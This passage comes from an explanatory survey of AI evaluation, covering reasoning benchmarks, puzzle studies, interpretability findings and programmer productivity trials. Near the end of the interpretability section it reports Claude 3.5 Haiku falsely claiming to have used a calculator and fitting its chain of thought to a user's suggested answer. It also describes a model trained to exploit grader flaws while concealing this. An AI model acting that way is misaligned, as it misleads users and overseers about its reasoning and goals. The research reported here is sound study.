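The irrelevant clauses caused much bigger drops. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats this part of the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then screened out questions whose added clause a reasonable reader could think relevant, which left only 117. On those, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable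 from no drop.

GPT-4o was in the original study and its drop disappeared too, so the improvement came from changing the questions, not from two years of progress. The post instead presents the result as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. If Apple's clauses were as ambiguous as the rejected ones, the original study overstated the problem even for 2024.

The filtering has a weakness, though, because GPT-5.5 decided which clauses were ambiguous, and AI models may tend to call a clause ambiguous if it would mislead a model. Removing those clauses would then remove the failures whether or not they were excusable. GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent of the clauses and Opus kept 36 per cent, and the two agreed only weakly on which to keep. Accuracy held up on both selections, which eases the concern, but neither was made by people.

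People also make this kind of mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children gave a number, often 36, because they had learned that every number in a school problem should be used. Their answers were wrong, as was the answer of 185 kiwis, but nobody concluded that the children couldn't reason.

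### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The team, again at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
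- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In blocks world, a player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, along with versions of the last two that answered without the long chain of thought. Each had about 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

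On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought matched or beat those with one. On medium-sized puzzles, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

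The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Its best point is that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's program marked models wrong for failing to find one. Apple's revised paper drops those cases and points out that the models had already mostly failed on the three-pair version, which takes only 11 crossings.

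Lawsen also argues that some answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13, and Apple has since dropped the sizes above 12. But the failures began at seven or eight discs, and eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes cut an answer short on purpose, and quotes an answer that stops "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain illegal moves, and with eight discs the first of those typically came around move 40 or 50.

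Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models could therefore state the method, but they could have memorised the program, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

### Why a long answer can collapse

Suppose a model knows the right method but makes a slip on one move in a thousand and never notices. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The chance of a flawless run is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 per cent. If the model slips on one move in a hundred, it has almost no chance:

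| Discs | Moves | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

The accuracy in the last column falls so steeply that it looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of discs. It falls this way because each extra disc doubles the length of the answer, while the method and the model's skill at each move stay the same. A collapse in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks the method.

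Apple replied to this argument with an experiment in which R1 always picked the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed with eight discs, so random choice of tokens wasn't the cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Without randomness, repeated attempts at the same puzzle are also nearly identical, so accuracy at each size is close to either zero or 100 per cent. With random sampling, R1 solved 18 per cent of its eight-disc attempts, a rate that a single fixed answer could not have shown.

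The position of the first mistake is more informative. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate of one per 100 moves, its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with 12. Its error rate apparently rose with the size of the puzzle instead of staying constant, perhaps because it had more discs to track. That rise doesn't imply that the model lacks the method.

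River crossing is better evidence for Apple's view. The puzzle takes 11 crossings with three pairs, so a model that gets 99 per cent of moves right should finish about 90 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, typically broke a rule around the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle, although it is the old jealous husbands puzzle with actors and agents in place of wives and husbands. A general planning method would not be so sensitive to how often a puzzle appears in the training data or to what its characters are called.

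In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain reran both puzzles. They found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they could work in stages, but easily solved river crossings with over 100 pairs when the puzzle was solvable. These crossings are easier than the number of pairs suggests. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, and repeating this will move any number of people. Moving three pairs with a two-person boat is much harder.

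Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software asked for one move at a time, supplied the strategy and the current position, and repeated each question until one answer led by several votes. If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong move will be the first to lead by three votes about once in a billion moves. The result confirms that occasional errors can add up to failure even when a system makes each move almost perfectly. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result is little evidence of whether the model could have found one itself.

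Apple objects to letting models use tools on these puzzles, and compares it to letting a student use software to do integrals in an exam. That objection is reasonable if the question is what the model can do unaided, but a customer who needs the right answer will pay for a model that uses tools.

### Defining a concept and misusing it

In "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (June 2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues start from why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly probably understands it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they may answer the same questions correctly without understanding. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin.

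Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, their average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 when classifying examples and 0.40 when producing or editing them.

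The scale for that task runs from 0 for perfect answers to 1 for guessing. With two possible answers, 0.55 means that the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, not 55 per cent of the time, as people often assume. A teacher would still expect far fewer errors from someone who had given a good definition.

The argument is weakest in assuming that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in a table of payoffs. To show that models fail in a way people don't, the researchers would have to ask the same follow-up questions of people who defined each concept correctly. Rhyme is also an awkward test, because a model receives numbered tokens that don't directly encode how a word sounds.

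In another test, the researchers asked models to produce an example of a concept and later asked them whether it was one. The models contradicted themselves at very different rates, and some of the reasoning models hardly ever did, so a single average hides large differences between models. Self-contradiction is good evidence of a fault even without a human comparison, because a model that rejects its own example must have been wrong at least once.

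### What a fair test needs

Researchers who change a question to test a model should also give the changed version to people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this in 2024 with letter puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" When they scrambled the alphabet and printed the new order above the puzzle, people still did well but GPT models did much worse. Without the human results, critics could have said that the scrambled puzzles were too hard.

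Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in a list, which language models were bad at. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did not carry the skill over to a new alphabet, but the analogy was apparently not the step it failed on.

In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied such incidental demands, which can make a model perform below its actual ability. They gave 13 open models pairs of tests that target the same ability but differ in what else they require. For example, a model has to produce the answer in one test, while in the other the researchers only compare the probabilities it assigns to two possible answers. Models did better when the extra demands were lower, and the difference was largest for small models and for those with less training.

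That complicates comparisons between models as well as between models and people. If a small model fails and a large one passes, the large one may have gained the ability, or it may only handle the format better. Format also affected results in arithmetic tests by Długosz and colleagues. When they changed the layout of the worked examples in their prompts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply, and many of its answers were empty.

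Models sometimes fail a test because they miss a fact about the world. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether models can track what other people believe. In the original story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still often answered "chocolate". Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the story explained that a transparent bag lets the person see what is inside.

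They interpreted this as showing that the models could represent beliefs but had failed to work out what the person could see. However, a sentence saying that the person can see the popcorn supplies most of the answer. A fairer control would add an equally explicit sentence to the original story, saying that the person can't see inside. A model that tracks beliefs should then answer "popcorn" when the person can see inside and "chocolate" when they can't.

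### From changed questions to mechanisms

When a model still succeeds after a test is changed, this shows that its capability holds under a wider range of conditions. GPT-4o, for example, can do school arithmetic with new names and numbers, not just the questions in GSM8K. A failure narrows the range, but only for the model tested. Apple's puzzles showed that several models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long sequences of moves, but not that language models in general have this limit. Because errors accumulate with each move, even a small gain in accuracy per move would probably let a model complete much longer sequences.

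Changed questions can also help to identify the mechanism behind a failure. A model that only checked for shared words would have made exactly the errors that BERT made on HANS. Most of the failures in GSM-Symbolic had several possible causes, and in such cases the test identifies a mechanism only if researchers then separate them. Długosz and colleagues tried to do this by changing the prompts, but they regard their explanations as hypotheses that researchers still need to check inside the models.

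Correct answers reveal less about a model's method than mistakes do. A model that correctly adds 27 and 62 in base 9 may add each column and carry at nine. It may instead convert the numbers to 25 and 56 in base 10, add them to get 81, and convert that back to 100 in base 9. Both methods give the correct answer to every sum. Their errors would probably differ, since forgetting a carry produces different mistakes from converting a number incorrectly, but a model that made no errors would not provide that evidence.

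## Evidence from inside the model

Anyone with a copy of a model can look inside it for the method it uses, instead of inferring that method from its mistakes. They can stop the model halfway through a sum, read every number it has computed so far, change some of them and let it continue. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, is relevant to the objection that good performance doesn't show that a system works the way people imagine.

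In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. Representational evidence shows what information is encoded in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Mechanistic evidence shows which of that information the model uses to produce its answer.

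In the story of the popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate", a model's answer that the person expects chocolate is behavioural evidence. If researchers can read from the model's activations both what the bag contains and what the person believes it contains, the model encodes the difference. If they then alter the encoded belief and the answer changes to match, the model relies on that encoding. According to van Duijn and colleagues, researchers have done something like this with two small models, but such evidence is scarce. Gathering it requires access to the model's parameters, which most leading companies keep secret.

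### Reading a network and changing it

The usual way to find out what a network encodes is probing, which works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on thousands of texts for which they know the answer to some question, such as whether the person in the story believes the bag holds chocolate.
2. At one layer, they save the activations for each text as a list of numbers, *h*.
3. They train a probe, a tiny separate program that computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, and answers yes if the result is positive. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the model alone.
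4. They test the probe on texts that it hasn't seen.

If the probe does well, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the hand doesn't use that information. A more complicated probe may also work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network, or on scrambled labels, and seeing how well it does.

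Researchers can find out what a model uses by deleting some of its activations (ablation), replacing them with activations from another text (patching), or pushing them in a chosen direction (steering). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

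The team, most of them at Anthropic, found groups of features that represented Texas. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to something recognisable. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin", the swap should not have changed its answer. However, their diagrams also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step method and the shortcut at once.

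### Three ways to add

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answers and there are many ways to reach them. Researchers have found at least three of these methods inside models.

On a clock face, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Addition on a clock with 113 hours works the same way, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of this kind. It soon got the training sums right but the others wrong, as if it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began getting nearly all the others right too, a jump that researchers call grokking.

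The network had learned to add by rotation. It converts each number into an angle by multiplying it by θ = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets the size of each step around the circle. It then combines the two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(θ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(θ*a*) cos(θ*b*) − sin(θ*a*) sin(θ*b*)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 if *c* is right and is smaller otherwise. If *k* were 1, an answer that was off by one would still score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The network therefore uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

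Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. The network could only guess without the five key frequencies, but it did slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also found that the rotation method began to form after about 1,400 training passes and was largely in place by 9,400, when the score on new sums had hardly moved. The score jumped only when training removed the memorised answers. For most of that time, someone looking only at test results would have concluded that the network was learning nothing useful.

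Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a very different kind of network, one that generates images.

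These networks can only add, whereas Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four general language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, which receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find the parts that do arithmetic, they ran the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. Then they gave it "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations of one part with the saved ones, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from 158 towards 38.

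About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough to produce the right answers to arithmetic problems. A neuron here is a single number computed from the layer's input. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded to even numbers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use "a bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers.

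The contrast between a collection of rules and an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose one rule says that the answer to 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180, another that it ends in 8, and a third that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No single rule gives the answer, but only 158 fits all three. Together the rules amount to a method, which a mathematician might even call an algorithm. Unlike column addition, it would need separate rules for every range of numbers, so it probably wouldn't work on numbers much larger than those in training.

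Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths that work in parallel. One estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92. The other uses a small memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The table's feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had not been told to add anything. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation from its start time and usual duration, and when it had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Journals number their volumes by year, and the year before *Polymer*'s first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This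 is good evidence that even a memorised table can be part of a fairly general ability.

### The model's account of itself

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They examined the model's computation in that conversation and found the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of carrying.

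Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Its training text contains many explanations in which people carry the one, so it learned to write similar explanations. Nothing in that text describes the model's own activations. The researchers can't rule out that the model also carried the one, because their tools miss much of what it computes. But its explanation is no reason to think it did, because it would probably have produced the same explanation either way.

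People also give false explanations for what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones. A false explanation therefore doesn't show that a model is stupid or that its answer is wrong, but it does mean that a chatbot's account of its reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its conclusion.

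A chain of thought is different because the model can use it to reach the answer. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku did this, the researchers gave it problems of varying difficulty. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model internally computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. It couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, which a harder problem required, and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no trace of any calculation.

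In a third case, the user said they had worked out the answer and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, but its chain of thought looked like an independent calculation that confirmed it.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggested answer, a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought changed to reach whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model kept getting 8 for the root of 64 and ended with the right answer. Anyone who relies on a chain of thought can run the same check by adding a misleading hint and seeing whether the steps change to fit it.

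### A game board and a solar system

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on millions of games, written only as lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probes misread fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. When the researchers changed a disc on this internal board so that it no longer matched the moves played, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the change.

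These first probes were complicated enough that they could have worked out some of the board themselves. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a later study by Nanda and others that removed this doubt by showing that the network did have an internal board, which a simple weighted sum can read. The researchers had expected the network to represent each disc as black or white, but the weighted sum works only when it is used to find whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

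A network's internal board can come from a messy mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues cite 2024 research that found the Othello network also uses many separate heuristics. It may track the whole board by applying many local rules.

The evidence from simulated planets points the other way. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a network with just over 100 million parameters on simulated solar systems, until its predictions of where the planets would go next were nearly perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had discovered Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, since Newton's law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance:

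*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

The researchers used another program to find the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. The program produced a nonsensical formula, and a different one when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network could predict orbits, but the forces it predicted did not follow from a single law.

This is strong evidence that good predictions don't imply a network has found the laws behind them. But predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces involved. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, a comparison Vafa and his colleagues also make. The network's failure with forces doesn't show whether it learned something like Kepler's geometry or only a set of local regularities. The method is also behavioural in a sense, because it infers what the network had learned from its answers after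 further training.

In an earlier study, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the turns taken by taxis in Manhattan, and it learned to give directions that were almost always valid. They then reconstructed its map of the city from its predictions and found impossible streets and flyovers. When they forced detours by closing 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 67 per cent.

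How the training data covers the world may explain much of the difference between these results. In Vafa's tests, a network trained on random Othello games had a coherent model of the game, while one trained on games by human champions didn't. Champions avoid most possible positions, just as taxi drivers avoid inefficient routes. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that language models mostly have world models in a weak sense, meaning that researchers can read facts about the world from their activations. In Llama-2, for example, researchers could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures. A world model in the strong sense would also be coherent, influence the language model's behaviour and carry over to new situations.

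Wes Gurnee, who worked on the studies of cities and dates and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, has since looked for more general internal structure. In July 2026, he and his colleagues used ablations to argue that part of a language model's activations, which they call the J-space, is involved in higher-order tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues list this among the sparse mechanistic evidence that bears on consciousness. An ablation can show that a task depends on some activity, but not what the activity represents. The Othello study is more convincing on that point, because changing a disc had the specific effect on legal moves that it should have.

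### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue against the view that language models only imitate patterns in text. They take understanding to consist in grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs.
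- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them, as when Nanda's network stopped relying on memorised sums and began to rotate.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge is not merely correlated with it, because the feature also affects what the model does. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

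Some researchers think a language model contains many mechanisms, some sophisticated and some crude, and uses them in parallel. They therefore think it makes more sense to ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task than whether language models understand in general. They don't claim that models understand everything they write about. Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description well. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, but it also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. It added numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with a memorised table for the last digit.

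This account makes sense of results that otherwise look contradictory, such as GPT-4's above-chance but unreliable performance in base 9. But it depends on a definition of understanding that Searle would reject, since he thought no arrangement of computations was enough. The evidence is also weakest for the most impressive kind of understanding, in which a network replaces facts with a rule. The clearest example is a one-layer network that only does clock arithmetic, and researchers who examined ordinary addition in much larger models found a less tidy mechanism.

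### Dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it what the people were feeling. Without the proper statistical corrections, the analysis found activity in the salmon's brain. The researchers wanted to show that testing thousands of places at once will turn up something by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that several standard interpretability methods, including probing and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Earlier that year, Thomas Heap and colleagues used a popular method to extract features from both trained and random language models. They then had another language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted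 when that feature would be active. By this measure, features from the random models were about as interpretable as those from the trained ones.

Even a random network responds to the word "bridge" differently from other words, so a method that looks for patterns can find a "bridge" feature in it. It can't find a feature that responds to both photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and Chinese descriptions of it, because a random network has no way of connecting them. Heap's result therefore undermines counting interpretable features as evidence that a model has learned concepts, but it casts much less doubt on the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

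Interventions are better evidence than labels, but they can also mislead. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough method of matching activations to the steps of an algorithm can perfectly match a random network to an algorithm for a task the network can't do. Also in 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched tiny networks trained on simple logical functions and found many sub-networks that could each account for the behaviour, and many interpretations of each sub-network. When several explanations fit equally well, finding one doesn't show that it is right.

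Nanda and colleagues' addition study stands up to this criticism better than Nikankin and colleagues' does. Nanda and colleagues predicted which few frequencies their network needed, and the network worked without the rest, so a rival explanation would have to account for the same result. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves by looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if it matched at least 60 per cent of the expected cases. Their results also don't explain the models' mistakes very well. The researchers expected the model to get a sum wrong when too few rules applied to it. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, although together they supported the right answer slightly less.

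The Claude 3.5 Haiku findings are demonstrations, since the researchers chose which cases to show. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method examines a simplified replacement for the model, they checked their explanations by intervening on the original. Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the interventions because they don't have the model's parameters. However, the results weren't always what the company expected. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the researchers studied rhyming verse to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead, but found that Claude chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. They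 found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

These findings can't be assumed to hold for the best current models. Nanda's network has one layer and performs one task. Nikankin's models receive most small numbers whole, and the researchers warn that a model that receives separate digits might add differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even in 2024. Newer models also write out long calculations or run code, so what they do internally for a single token explains less of the final answer. Anthropic says that understanding what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Nobody could use this method to trace the far longer work behind the Navier–Stokes proof and find out whether the system had grasped how fluids behave.

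If a network that learns only to predict moves can build an internal board, the training objective alone is no reason to deny that a larger network has a similar internal model. But a larger network may also predict well without finding the underlying law, as in the orbit study, so accurate predictions alone don't establish that it has one. Neither study shows which of the two a model such as GPT-6 Astra does on a given task.

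### When behaviour and mechanism disagree

Suppose a model has answered ten thousand varied sums correctly, and researchers then discover that it uses a collection of heuristics. Careful tests have established that the model can do sums of that kind, and the discovery doesn't change that. It can only correct what people believed about the model's method, and on that question good mechanistic evidence should outweigh any number of right answers.

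Internal evidence should also change what people expect in untested conditions. Suppose an observer thinks a model has a 67 per cent chance of using a general method of adding, as after the unfamiliar test in the earlier example. The model would get 90 per cent of sums with much larger numbers right if it used a general method, and 10 per cent if it used a shortcut, so the observer should expect it to get about 63 per cent right. Interpretability researchers then find rules tied to particular ranges of numbers, which is ten times as likely if the model uses a shortcut. The chance of a general method drops to about 17 per cent, and the expected score to about 23 per cent. But if the observer then tries a thousand large sums and the model gets 900 right, the observer should rely on that result rather than the forecast.

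Mechanistic findings are most useful when they lead to a specific test. If Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates a sum and works out the last digit separately, a bad estimate should make its answer wrong by exactly ten in either direction, so 36 + 59 might come out as 85 or 105. Failing to carry the one would produce only 85. Anyone could check this by giving the model many sums and counting the errors in each direction.

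Tests may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere if it acts differently when examined. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that grade models during training, and to keep quiet about it. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse, one of the habits the flaws rewarded, fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

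Interviewing that model would probably not have revealed its goal, but examining its internals did, and the researchers confirmed the finding by changing the model's behavior. However, they knew what to look for because their colleagues had planted the goal. Internal evidence might be the only warning of a goal that nobody planted, or of a failure too rare or dangerous to provoke in a test, but current methods would often miss it.

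## Studies of AI in real work

Most people who pay for an AI model care more about whether it helps them do their jobs than about how it works. Test scores are an uncertain guide to this, because a test question usually contains everything needed to answer it and someone else marks the answer. At work, the instructions leave things out, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough, and mistakes cost money.

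### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR, the group behind the time-horizon estimates, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time but are now several generations old.

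When they could use AI, the programmers took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. For a job that takes an hour without AI, that means they thought they had finished in 48 minutes when they had taken about 71. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

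The programmers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But they didn't do the same job both with and without AI, so a programmer who takes 71 minutes with AI never finds out that the job could have taken 60 without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may have made it feel faster. Users' reports that AI saves them time are therefore weak evidence that it does.

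Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help. The projects were also large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

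The trial's main weakness is that it covered only 16 programmers, all experts working on code they knew well. They also reported their own times, but people who believed that AI was speeding them up had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long they took with it. Other programmers may well benefit more. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 programmers and found that those using an early code-completion tool finished 26 per cent more tasks, with the less experienced gaining the most.

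### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 people, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, the returning participants took 18 per cent less time (the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), so both results are compatible with no effect.

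METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

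Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight still take ten hours each but the other two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82. If the programmer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, the trial will find no effect.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and bases this partly on conversations with participants. That is plausible, but METR's first trial showed that participants can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. Programmers' refusal to work without AI shows that they like it, but not necessarily that it makes them faster. Many people in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

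### A company that doubled its output

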